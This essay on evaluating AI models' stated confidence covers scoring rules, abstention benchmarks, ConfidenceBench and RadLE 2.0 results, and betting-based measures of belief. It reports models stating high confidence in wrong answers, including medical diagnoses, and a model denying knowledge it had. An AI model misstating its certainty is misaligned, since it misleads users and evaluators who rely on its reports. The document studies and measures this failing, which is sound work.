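A probability also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it, which philosophers since John Maynard Keynes have called the weight of the evidence. Weight affects how easily the probability would change. Suppose a developer tests two coding agents, each with a fixed but unknown success rate, and begins by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After s successes in n tasks, her probability that the next task succeeds should be

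$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

An agent with 8 successes in 8 tasks gets 0.9. So does an agent with 899 successes in 998.

| Agent's record | Next task succeeds | Next task succeeds, after two more failures | Next ten tasks all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 899 of 998 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The agents are equally good for a single bet on the next task. If the break-even threshold is 0.8, the developer should bet on either. But two more failures would change her decision only about the lightly tested agent, so she has more reason to keep testing that one. She should also give it a better chance of completing ten tasks in a row, because its true success rate could well be close to 1.

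Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks it is a mistake to expect one probability to convey all this. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he compares a fair coin, a coin that is probably biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". The probability of heads is 0.5 in all three cases, although we know far more about the fair coin. Alexander says the number describes the balance between the outcomes, and that ordinary words leave out just as much. He would say "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism, because of dozens of excellent studies, and "no" if asked whether drinking monkey blood does, because nobody has ever proposed it. Both answers are the same word, but anyone who wants to know how much evidence he has for either can ask.

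The example of the coding agents supports him up to a point. Probabilities do express the difference between the agents, though not in the column for the next task. An evaluator could reveal that difference by asking how the estimate would change after two failures. So an evaluator who can still gather evidence, or who will rely on a system repeatedly, should ask for more than one probability. The objection is to using a single number, not to using probabilities. "Know" may also convey something that "no" leaves out. Many people would say they know that vaccines don't cause autism but hesitate to say they know that monkey blood doesn't. But "know" conveys this unreliably, since people might hesitate for other reasons, such as what is at stake.

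Some Bayesians would include the missing information in the credence itself by using a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. A fair coin might get exactly 0.5, and the unknown process a range from 0.3 to 0.7. This matches the traders in the last section who left a wide gap between their buying and selling prices when they had little evidence.

A range doesn't always determine what to do, though. Suppose one bet wins $15 if the process gives heads and loses $10 if it gives tails, and another bet has the same stakes with the outcomes reversed. With a credence between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected value of each bet is between a loss of $2.50 and a gain of $7.50. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest expected value will refuse both, even though together they pay $5 whatever happens. The philosopher Adam Elga used bets like these in 2010 to argue that rational credences must be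 precise. A defender of ranges can answer that people should judge the two bets together, or adopt a less cautious rule. For an evaluator, a range is probably more useful as a report of how much the estimate could change than as a guide to which bets to accept.

### Papineau's case against knowledge

David Papineau thinks people would decide better if they stopped caring about knowledge. In *The disvalue of knowledge*, Papineau (2019) calls the concept a relic of a bygone age and argues that it does harm, especially in criminal courts. He made the same case in a magazine essay, which the critical blog post *Knowledge is awesome* (2019) quotes at length.

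Papineau's main example is a prison yard with 100 prisoners, 99 of whom attack a guard. One of the 100 is on trial, and there is no other evidence. He is 99% likely to be guilty, but almost everyone agrees that the court shouldn't convict him. Yet courts do convict on the word of a reliable eyewitness, which Papineau says makes guilt about 95% likely. If both figures are right, 50 of every 1,000 people convicted on eyewitness evidence would be innocent, compared with 10 of every 1,000 convicted on statistics like those from the yard. Papineau says that philosophers have searched hard for the logic in this preference and that there isn't any. People feel that they gain knowledge from eyewitnesses but not from statistics, and this feeling makes courts less accurate.

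He finds the same fault in how people treat lottery tickets. People buy tickets at terrible prices because they don't "know" they will lose. Then they read in the newspaper that only four of their six numbers came up, decide that they now know, and throw the ticket away. But if the newspaper is unreliable, Papineau says, its report could have raised the chance that the ticket won.

That is possible, but the blog post is right that it makes a poor example of harm. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, a ticket matches exactly four numbers about 13,500 times as often as it matches all six. The newspaper's report therefore raises the chance of a jackpot only if the paper gets two of the six numbers wrong in more than about one draw in 1,000. Even if it did so in one draw in ten, the odds against the jackpot would still be more than 100,000 to 1, so throwing the ticket away would cost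 almost nothing.

The prison yard is a much stronger example. The blog post's reply is that statistics are about a population, while eyewitness testimony is about an individual. This is true, but it doesn't explain why a court should accept more errors to get evidence about individuals. Littlejohn, in *Truth, Knowledge, and the Standard of Proof in Criminal Law*, opposes convicting on statistics alone but admits the expected-value argument for it is powerful.

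David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher say it is a kind of fetishism to want verdicts to amount to knowledge, and they ask how many extra murders and rapes philosophers who want this would accept to achieve it. Ross (2022), in *The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology*, answers part of this charge. He argues that courts would convict fewer innocent people if they required knowledge in addition to the existing standard of proof. He concedes that they would also acquit more guilty people, some of whom would commit further crimes. He defends the requirement by appealing to the court's role in holding people to account and to the conditions under which society can regard its verdicts as legitimate.

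Enoch, Spectre and Fisher had themselves offered a more practical reason in 2012: convicting on sensitive evidence gives people an incentive to obey the law. A prisoner who expects the court to convict everyone who was in the yard gains nothing by staying out of the attack, but he has a reason to stay out if he expects it to convict only those whom a witness saw joining in. The preference for eyewitnesses therefore has some justification, but it rests on consequences, and Papineau could accept it without giving knowledge any special importance.

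A complete ban on statistical evidence is also hard to defend. In *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions*, Ross considers a bus that injures a pedestrian on a route where the Blue Company runs 75% of the buses and the Red Company 25%. Many people think these shares alone aren't enough to hold the Blue Company liable. He then adds tyre marks from a brand fitted to 90% of Blue buses and 5% of Red ones, and a hubcap of a kind found on 96% of Blue buses and 2% of Red ones. If the tyres and hubcaps are independent, the odds that the bus was Blue rise from 3:1 to 54:1 with the tyre marks, and to 2,592:1 with the hubcap as well. All the evidence is still statistical, but it is difficult to believe that the pedestrian should get nothing.

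Papineau is right about an evaluator who only wants to decide whether to act on one answer, with fixed stakes. A well-calibrated credence of 0.99 is equally useful to her whether it comes from general statistics or from evidence about that particular answer. But evaluators usually have many answers and want to know which ones to trust. Like the holder of a lottery ticket, Model A in the first section would have had the same confidence whether a given answer was right or wrong, because it gave every answer a probability of 0.7. In this setting, the complaint that bare statistics don't give knowledge is largely a complaint about poor discrimination, and AUROC measures discrimination without relying on the concept of knowledge.

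### Benchmarks that count declined answers

Even so, several widely used tests of language models sort answers into categories instead of asking for probabilities. One of them, SimpleQA, released by OpenAI in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single agreed answer. A second language model classifies every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I think it's Boston, but I'm not sure" counts as incorrect if the right answer is Chicago, so SimpleQA in effect treats a hedged answer as a tentative claim about the city, not a claim about a probability.

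SimpleQA combines two figures, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. Their harmonic mean is the F-score. If a model attempts a of N questions and gets c right, this simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{N+a}$$

Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator and, with probability p, adds 2 to the numerator. This raises the score on average if p is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 0.4 therefore gains by guessing whenever it is more than 20% sure, and the threshold is lower for a weaker model.

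In OpenAI's original results, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and declined 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined 35.0%. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4 to 35.0, although it gave far more wrong answers. Newer models have replaced both, but the scoring problem isn't specific to them.

AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published in November 2025, asks 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses a point for each wrong one and gets nothing for declining, and the total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. Under this rule, answering raises a model's expected score when its chance of being right is above 0.5. Applied to the SimpleQA results, the rule would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet (−7.2) ahead of GPT-4o (−22.6), reversing their order.

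At the launch of AA-Omniscience, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 later that month, mostly because it answered more questions correctly (53%). On 88% of the rest, it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate and reports it separately because a model can score well overall despite a high rate.

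AbstentionBench, published in 2025 by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, tests whether models decline to answer questions that they shouldn't answer as they stand. The questions come from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and others leave out information that the answer depends on. A judge model decides whether each response abstains, and the main score is the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Across the 20 models tested, training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. Recognizing that a question has no answer differs from recognizing that one doesn't know the answer, so a model could do well on AbstentionBench and still guess at every trivia question. A model that declined every question would also get a perfect score, so the score needs to be read alongside the model's accuracy on answerable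 questions.

None of these scores can distinguish a model that lacks confidence from one that is cautious. Suppose two models each face 100 questions. Each answers 50, getting 48 right and 2 wrong, and declines the other 50. Both score 46 under the AA-Omniscience rule. But the cautious model has a credence of 0.9 in each answer it withholds, because it answers only when its credence is above 0.95. The unsure model has a credence of only 0.3 in each answer it withholds. If both are well calibrated and have to answer everything, the cautious model will get about 93 right and the unsure one about 63, for scores of about 86 and 26.

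The knowledge rule for assertion gives a model another reason to decline to answer. A model that followed the rule might have a credence of 0.99 in an answer and still decline to give it, because its evidence was as general as the lottery player's. It would again receive the same score of zero.

An evaluator can separate these cases to some extent by making the model guess whenever it declines to answer. Park and colleagues did something close to this, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was usually right even when it had said that it didn't know, so a lack of correct answers can't explain many of those denials. The model may have been cautious, or may have had little idea how often it would be right. To tell which, the evaluator has to measure the model's credence, either by asking for a probability or by stating a penalty for errors and seeing whether it answers.

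## The case for asking for a probability and scoring it

The cautious and unsure models in the last section had the same score when they could decline to answer. An evaluator can tell them apart by making both answer all 100 questions and state a probability for each answer. Suppose both state 0.96 for the 50 questions they chose to answer before. For the other 50, the cautious model states 0.9 and gets 45 right, while the unsure model states 0.3 and gets 15 right. Their Brier scores are 0.06 and 0.12 (lower is better).

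The economists Harrison, Ross and Swarthout make the same case about tests for people in *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness and Literacy* (2024). They point out that a multiple-choice answer reveals at best which option someone thinks most likely. A person who is 30% sure of an option and a person who is 99% sure tick the same box. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) applies a similar argument to language models. It adds that if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model does best by always guessing.

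Asking for a number creates a new problem because a system might score better by stating a number other than its credence. The evaluator therefore needs a scoring rule under which a system can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed his score in 1950 for weather forecasts that stated probabilities. If a system states a probability r that its answer is right, it loses (1 − r)² when the answer is right and r² when it is wrong. Suppose its credence is p. Then its expected loss is

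$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Both sides multiply out to p − 2pr + r². The term p(1 − p) is the same whatever the system states. The term (r − p)² is zero if the system states its credence and positive if it states anything else, so honesty gives the lowest expected loss. A system with a credence of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.16 if it states 0.8, 0.1825 if it states 0.95 and 0.20 if it states 1. Understating raises the expected loss as much as overstating by the same amount, so stating 0.65 also gives 0.1825.

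Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The other common one is the logarithmic score, under which the system loses −ln r if it is right and −ln(1 − r) if it is wrong. The slope of the expected loss is

$$-\frac{p}{r} + \frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

This is zero only at r = p, so honestly reporting p is again the best policy. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident errors.

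| Stated probability | Brier loss if wrong | Logarithmic loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Under the logarithmic score, each tenfold cut in the stated chance of error adds 2.3 to the loss if the answer is wrong. The Brier loss can't exceed 1, so it is almost the same for a wrong answer given at 99% as for one given at 99.9%. This difference matters to anyone who relies on answers given with near certainty. In Xiong and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4 got 93.6% of its school arithmetic problems right and stated 100% for all of them, which gives a Brier score of 0.064. Stating 93.6% each time would have lowered that only to 0.060, but it would have lowered the average logarithmic loss from infinity to 0.24.

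That infinity is also the main argument against using the logarithmic score. One mistake in the answer key could give a model an infinite loss, however good its other answers were. An evaluator can avoid this by treating every 100% as some lower figure, but then the result depends on which figure she picks. GPT-4's average loss would be 0.30 if she read 100% as 99%, and 0.44 if she read it as 99.9%. The Brier score is easier to use with models that often state 100%, but a low Brier score isn't evidence that a model's "99.9%" is accurate.

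Both rules treat the two directions of error alike, so a wrong answer at 0.99 costs the same as a right answer at 0.01. For many users the wrong answer is far worse. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* proposes a score that penalizes overconfident errors much more heavily, and proves that truthful confidence still gives the best expected result. An evaluator can therefore choose which errors should cost most without giving up the reward for honesty. (One can also derive the Brier score by adding up bets at many different odds, as the next section explains.)

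A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but this incentive affects a model's answers only if the model is trying to score well. Evaluators often don't tell a model how they will score its probabilities, and even a model given the rule might not answer in a way that maximizes its score. The rule still affects developers, who have no reason to prefer a model that exaggerates if they choose between models by a proper score or train models on one. Under an improper rule, they might unintentionally select for exaggeration.

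### A plausible rule that rewards exaggeration

Suppose a benchmark asks a system to rate its confidence from 0 to 4. A right answer gains points in proportion to the rating, and a wrong answer loses the same number. This looks fair, since a system that claims more also risks more. But if each level is worth k points and the system chooses level c, its expected score is

$$kc\,p - kc\,(1-p) = kc\,(2p-1)$$

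If p is above 0.5, the expected score rises with each level, so the system should choose 4. If p is below 0.5, it should choose 0. A system that is 55% sure and one that is 99% sure therefore do best by giving the same rating, and the evaluator learns only that both are more than 50% sure. With 10 points at the top level, a system that is 55% sure of each of 100 answers would expect to gain 100 points by rating them all 4, and 25 by rating them all 1.

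Something close to this rule may be in use in medicine. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of RadLE, a test of diagnosis from medical images built by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the lab's newer version, RadLE 2.0, which tests 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. Each model gives a diagnosis and a confidence rating from 0 to 4, or says "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses "a matching number" if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case.

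Whether RadLE 2.0 rewards exaggeration depends on the points for the lower ratings. The Decoder's article doesn't give them, and it reports that the lab has announced a full paper but not yet published it. If the points are proportional to the rating, the rule does reward exaggeration. Equal gains and losses at the top can work, but the penalty has to shrink faster than the reward as the rating falls, or the lower ratings will never be worth choosing. Suppose a middle rating gained 6 points for a right answer and lost 2 for a wrong one. If p is the system's credence that its answer is right, the expected score would be 8p − 2 for the middle rating and 20p − 10 for the top one. The system would do best by declining when p was below 0.25, choosing the middle rating when p was between 0.25 and two-thirds, and choosing the top rating when p was higher.

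The radiologists scored 988.7 on the main measure, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, almost matching the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a separate index of how well a model hands uncertain cases to a specialist. The accuracy gap was much larger in the first version of the test, where radiologists scored 83% and the best model about 30%.

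The main score reflects accuracy as well as self-assessment. If a top-confidence answer gains 10 points when right and loses 10 when wrong, a system that claimed full confidence in all 200 cases would score 760 if it got 138 right. The lab's statement that several models would have done much better by declining more often is stronger evidence of overconfidence. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, declining helps only where a model is wrong more than half the time. The problem was worst among open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and models trained for medicine. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

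*Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested six models on 4,102 images, nearly all of them slices from brain scans. The models answered almost every question, and their average stated confidence in wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97. Between 33% and 46% of their answers were wrong but stated with high confidence. *SciPredict*, which tests models on predicting the results of scientific experiments, reports that leading models are about as accurate as human experts but fail to distinguish their reliable predictions from their unreliable ones.

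### Splitting the Brier score

A single Brier score doesn't show whether a model has poor calibration, poor discrimination or just hard questions. To separate these, an evaluator can group answers that have the same stated probability. Suppose group k contains n_k of the n answers, the model states r_k for each of them, and a share a_k are right. If the share right over the whole test is a, then

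$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(r_k-a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a)$$

The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero if the stated probability in every group matches the share of right answers. The second sum measures discrimination. It is larger when the groups differ more in accuracy, and it lowers the Brier score. The last term measures how difficult the questions are for that model, and equals the score the model would get by always stating its overall accuracy.

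Models A and B from the first section are both perfectly calibrated and right 70% of the time. Model A gives every answer a probability of 0.7, so its discrimination is zero. Model B assigns 0.95 to 60% of its answers and 0.325 to the rest, so its discrimination is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.325 − 0.7)², or about 0.094. A third model, Model C, gives the same answers as Model B but assigns 0.99 instead of 0.95, and 0.7 instead of 0.325.

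| Model | Calibration error | Discrimination | Difficulty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.094 | 0.21 | 0.116 |
| C | 0.057 | 0.094 | 0.21 | 0.173 |

Model C has a better Brier score than Model A, and it should, because relabelling its stated probabilities of 0.99 as 0.95 and 0.7 as 0.325 turns it into Model B, whereas no relabelling can improve Model A. Expected calibration error (ECE) nevertheless ranks Model C far below Model A, at 0.174 against zero.

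The difficulty term can make comparisons between models misleading. It peaks at 0.25 when a model gets half its answers right and falls as accuracy moves away from 50% in either direction. For example, a random guesser on four-option questions can expect 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75), which beats Model A's 0.21 even though Model A is right far more often. A system that was always wrong and always stated a probability of zero would get a perfect Brier score. So an evaluator who wants useful answers should always read the score alongside the accuracy.

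### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, around the Brier score. It has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, which the first author wrote himself and keeps private so that models can't learn them in training. They come in four groups of 50. Some ask about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Others need precise arithmetic, or ask for a particular word from a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The last group is meant to be unknowable to anyone who wasn't there, for example the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

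The prompt requires a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. The sample reply uses 75. The prompt doesn't mention the Brier score. Each of the 15 models answered the whole set three times. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

According to the paper's stated method, a refusal or unreadable reply counts as a random answer with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would inflate the score of a model that refuses the hardest questions. But most refusals were on the questions about books, where models declined to reproduce copyrighted text, so counting them as guesses treats a model's copyright policy as uncertainty. The paper's results table also counts only the answers that models didn't refuse, so it is unclear whether the scores include refusals.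 This matters most for GPT-5 Nano, which refused 18.7% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini, which refused about 12%.

The last column of the table below shows how much each Brier score improves on the score the model would get by giving its overall accuracy as its probability every time. This improvement equals discrimination minus calibration error.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Improvement on a constant |
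|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.070 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.047 |
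| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.012 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | −0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | −0.120 |

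The two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, have the same Brier score. Gemini answered more questions correctly, but Opus's stated confidence improved its score about twice as much as Gemini's did, compared with giving every answer the same probability. The volunteer's confidence was more informative than any model's by this measure, although with one person and 200 questions the lead over Opus may be luck. The volunteer's accuracy is also reported inconsistently. It was 88% in mathematics, 92% on physical situations, 56% on books and 28% on unknowable questions, which averages 66% over four equal groups, but the table gives 70.5%.

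Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than the 0.1875 baseline, partly because it got a third of the questions wrong. Its confidence still had some value, since it scored 0.029 better than it would have by giving the same probability for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better by stating 55% for every answer. Nearly all its probabilities were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little to do with whether it was right.

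Larger models mostly scored better than smaller ones from the same generation, and more reasoning mostly helped. However, GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting did worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano, and the difference between GPT-5's standard and high settings is within the variation between runs. That variation understates the uncertainty because all three runs used the same 200 questions.

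On the unknowable questions, models tended to state 25% even though they were right far more often. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence and prefer it to overconfidence. The result might also mean that the questions aren't quite unknowable, since some colours are more common for a kiosk than others. Or the models may have followed the prompt, which defines a guess as 25%. In that case, they recognized that they were guessing but didn't estimate how often their guesses were right.

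The newest models on ConfidenceBench are from the Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 generations. RadLE 2.0 includes later ones, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, but its score doesn't measure calibration, and radiology is a much narrower subject. An evaluator can't assume from either test that a newer model is right 90% of the time when it says "90%". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models, so a later release can do worse even within one company's range.

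### How the form of the question changes the number

Xiong and colleagues found that language models tend to state a few high, round percentages. This bunching makes it hard to choose a threshold for accepting answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) measured confidence in trivia answers by the probability that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave to an answer being correct. So many answers had almost the highest possible confidence that no threshold could accept a reasonable share of the right ones without also accepting 24% of the wrong ones. The model didn't have to write a number, so a habit of writing round numbers can't fully explain the bunching.

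One remedy is to ask for more than one answer, because having to name a second possibility may lower a model's confidence in the first. Tian and colleagues found a small benefit from asking for two guesses. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked for a full distribution, which lists all the possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1. For questions without fixed options, the model could put some probability on "None of the above". The researchers compared three formats on multiple-choice questions (mostly medical) and on open questions. The table gives some of their Brier scores, along with results from a separate test on olympiad mathematics.

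| Model and questions | One probability | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.197 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4.1, open | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.264 | 0.225 | 0.178 |
| DeepSeek-V3, open | 0.301 | 0.284 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.426 | 0.392 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.609 | 0.539 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-4B, olympiad mathematics | 0.240 | 0.271 | 0.298 |

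These effects are large. For GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice questions, changing the format reduced the Brier score by 0.10, about the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ConfidenceBench. The models tested are older than the leaders on that benchmark, and the effect may well be smaller for newer models, since it was largest for the weakest model tested.

The kind of improvement varied by model. GPT-4.1's AUROC, the chance that a right answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one, rose from 0.648 to 0.760 on the multiple-choice questions. Asking for a distribution therefore gave the evaluator information she couldn't have got by relabelling the single probabilities. Qwen3-4B's AUROC rose only from 0.658 to 0.670, so most of its gain was in calibration. It answered 54.5% of these questions correctly, and stating that figure every time would have scored about 0.248, almost the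 same as the 0.247 its distributions scored.

Making the probabilities add up to 1 accounts for much of the benefit. When Wang and colleagues dropped that instruction, GPT-4.1's score on the multiple-choice questions worsened from 0.163 to 0.236. Rescaling the numbers afterwards so that they added up to 1 brought it back to 0.159. On the open questions, however, rescaling gave GPT-4.1 a worse AUROC than having the model make the numbers add up itself (0.674 against 0.718). Including "None of the above" also helped on the open questions, because it let a model assign some probability to the right answer being one it hadn't listed. This option was especially important for Qwen3-4B, whose score worsened from 0.333 to 0.476 without it.

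Asking Qwen3-4B for a distribution on the olympiad mathematics problems lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653, and worsened its Brier score from 0.240 to 0.298. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model working step by step towards one result has no natural list of alternatives. Asking for two guesses also reduced accuracy, to 68.4%, and worsened the Brier score, but it raised the AUROC to 0.774. Training on the task removed most of the damage. Because asking a system how sure it is can make its answers worse, an evaluator should compare its accuracy with and without the request.

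Wang and Stengel-Eskin think much overconfidence comes from suggestibility, a tendency to rate a claim as likely merely because it appears in the prompt. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give a 60% probability that he was born in 1980 and, in another conversation, a 60% probability that he was born in 1990. Their method has the model generate alternatives to its own answer, called distractors, and rate each one without the others in the prompt. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the sum of all the ratings, including the original's. For example, if a model answers "Chicago" with a confidence of 0.9, and gives 0.6 to "Boston" and 0.3 to "Detroit", its adjusted confidence in Chicago is 0.9/1.8, or 0.5.

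If the total is less than 1, the method keeps the original figure, because the right answer may be missing from the list. A second, smaller model checks which alternatives contradict the answer, and gives less weight to those that don't or that repeat one another. Without this step, "Chicago" and "Chicago, Illinois" would count as rivals. The calculation assumes that suggestion inflates the answer and its rivals in the same proportion. This assumption is more convenient than established, though the evidence for suggestibility itself is reasonable. Total confidence tended to be higher on questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, but it was also above 1 on many that the model got right, where the method will lower confidence in a correct answer.

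The final figure is the average of this adjusted confidence and answer consistency, which is how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The two can favor different answers. On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's most likely answer was also the one it rated highest only 592 times. Compared with the best existing method, the combination reduced ECE by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA, 0.092 on SimpleQA and 0.055 on claims in biographies. With ten calls to the model per question, it did better than answer consistency alone with 100.

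Half of that figure comes from the model's observed behavior, so it is no longer purely a stated probability. In some settings, adding stated probabilities doesn't help. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 16 answers per question on a broad multiple-choice test and weighted each answer by the single probability the model gave it. This produced worse confidence estimates than ignoring the probabilities and counting how often each answer came up. Weighting by full probability distributions did better than counting, and needed roughly a sixth of the computation to match the best Brier score of the strongest rival method.

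A calibration figure therefore depends on both the model and how it was asked for its confidence. If a hospital reads that a model has a low ECE but words the request differently, it can't assume the figure still applies. It would do better to collect and score a few hundred answers to its own questions, using the exact prompt its staff will use.

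## The case for reading confidence from bets

People often sound surer than they are. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), called betting the usual test of whether someone firmly believes what he says. A man may speak as though he couldn't be mistaken and gladly bet one ducat on his claim, but when asked to bet ten, he notices for the first time that he may well be wrong.

How much we can infer from his refusal depends on what he stood to win. Suppose the other side puts up one ducat both times. Risking one ducat then breaks even at a credence of 0.5 and risking ten breaks even at about 0.91, so his credence is probably somewhere in between. But if the other side matches his stake, both bets break even at 0.5. A credence that justified risking one ducat would then justify risking ten, so he must have refused for another reason. Perhaps he can't afford the loss, or the size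 of the bet has made him less confident, which is roughly how Kant describes it.

Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager?*, reads the test as one-sided: refusing the bet proves a man lacks the conviction he claimed, but accepting it doesn't prove he has it. The point about acceptance is fair, since people sometimes bet for fun. But refusal proves less than Merle claims, because a man with a firm conviction may still dislike gambling. The test is more symmetrical for credences, because refusing a bet is evidence of a credence below the break-even threshold and accepting it is evidence of one above.

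A bet makes a model choose between answering and declining, which is closer to what users need it to get right than stating a probability is. Stated probabilities also depend heavily on how the evaluator asks for them, and a model that writes "90%" may only be producing a phrase that often follows such questions.

### Ramsey, de Finetti and the Dutch book

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, devised a way to measure belief by betting in his essay "Truth and Probability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, he wrote the essay in 1926 but didn't publish it. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed much the same idea independently.

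In de Finetti's version, a person names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if some claim is true. Somebody else then decides whether to buy the ticket from her at that price or make her buy it. If her credence is 0.8, she should name 80 cents. If she names 90 cents, the other person can make her pay 10 cents more than the ticket is worth to her, and if she names 70 cents, he can make her sell it for 10 cents less. She has no reason to name a higher or lower price than she thinks the ticket is worth because she doesn't know whether she will have to buy or sell.

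Ramsey counted many ordinary choices as bets, such as going to the station in the belief that a train will run. In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the way but could walk across a field to ask. If the wrong road would delay him by an hour and he would spend up to six minutes asking, his credence that he has chosen the right road is 1 − 6/60, or 0.9. An evaluator could apply the same reasoning to a coding agent that can pay for an extra test before it submits a repair. The more it will pay, the less sure it presumably is that the repair works.

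Both men argued that a person's prices should obey the rules of probability, because otherwise an opponent can sell her a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that David Soul comes from Chicago, 0.5 that he comes from Boston and 0.3 that he comes from Detroit, and at those prices will buy a ticket on each city that pays $1 if he comes from there. The three tickets cost $1.40, and at most one of them can pay. The model loses 40 cents if Soul comes from one of the three cities, and $1.40 if he comes from anywhere else. The models in the first section whose confidence in four options added up to 315% would pay $3.15 for tickets that return $1.

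If a model's prices obey the rules of probability, no set of bets at those prices can guarantee it a loss (a Dutch book). But consistent prices can still be very inaccurate. A model that gives Boston 0.9 and Chicago 0.1 is safe from a Dutch book even if the right answer is Chicago. The Dutch book also assumes that the model will trade at the prices it gives, and a model that states inconsistent probabilities might refuse the bets.

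Ramsey later claimed less for the method. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced his earlier psychological reading of degrees of belief and treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility. An evaluator who infers credences from a model's choices therefore needs some evidence that this theory roughly fits the model.

### How a penalty turns "I don't know" into a bet

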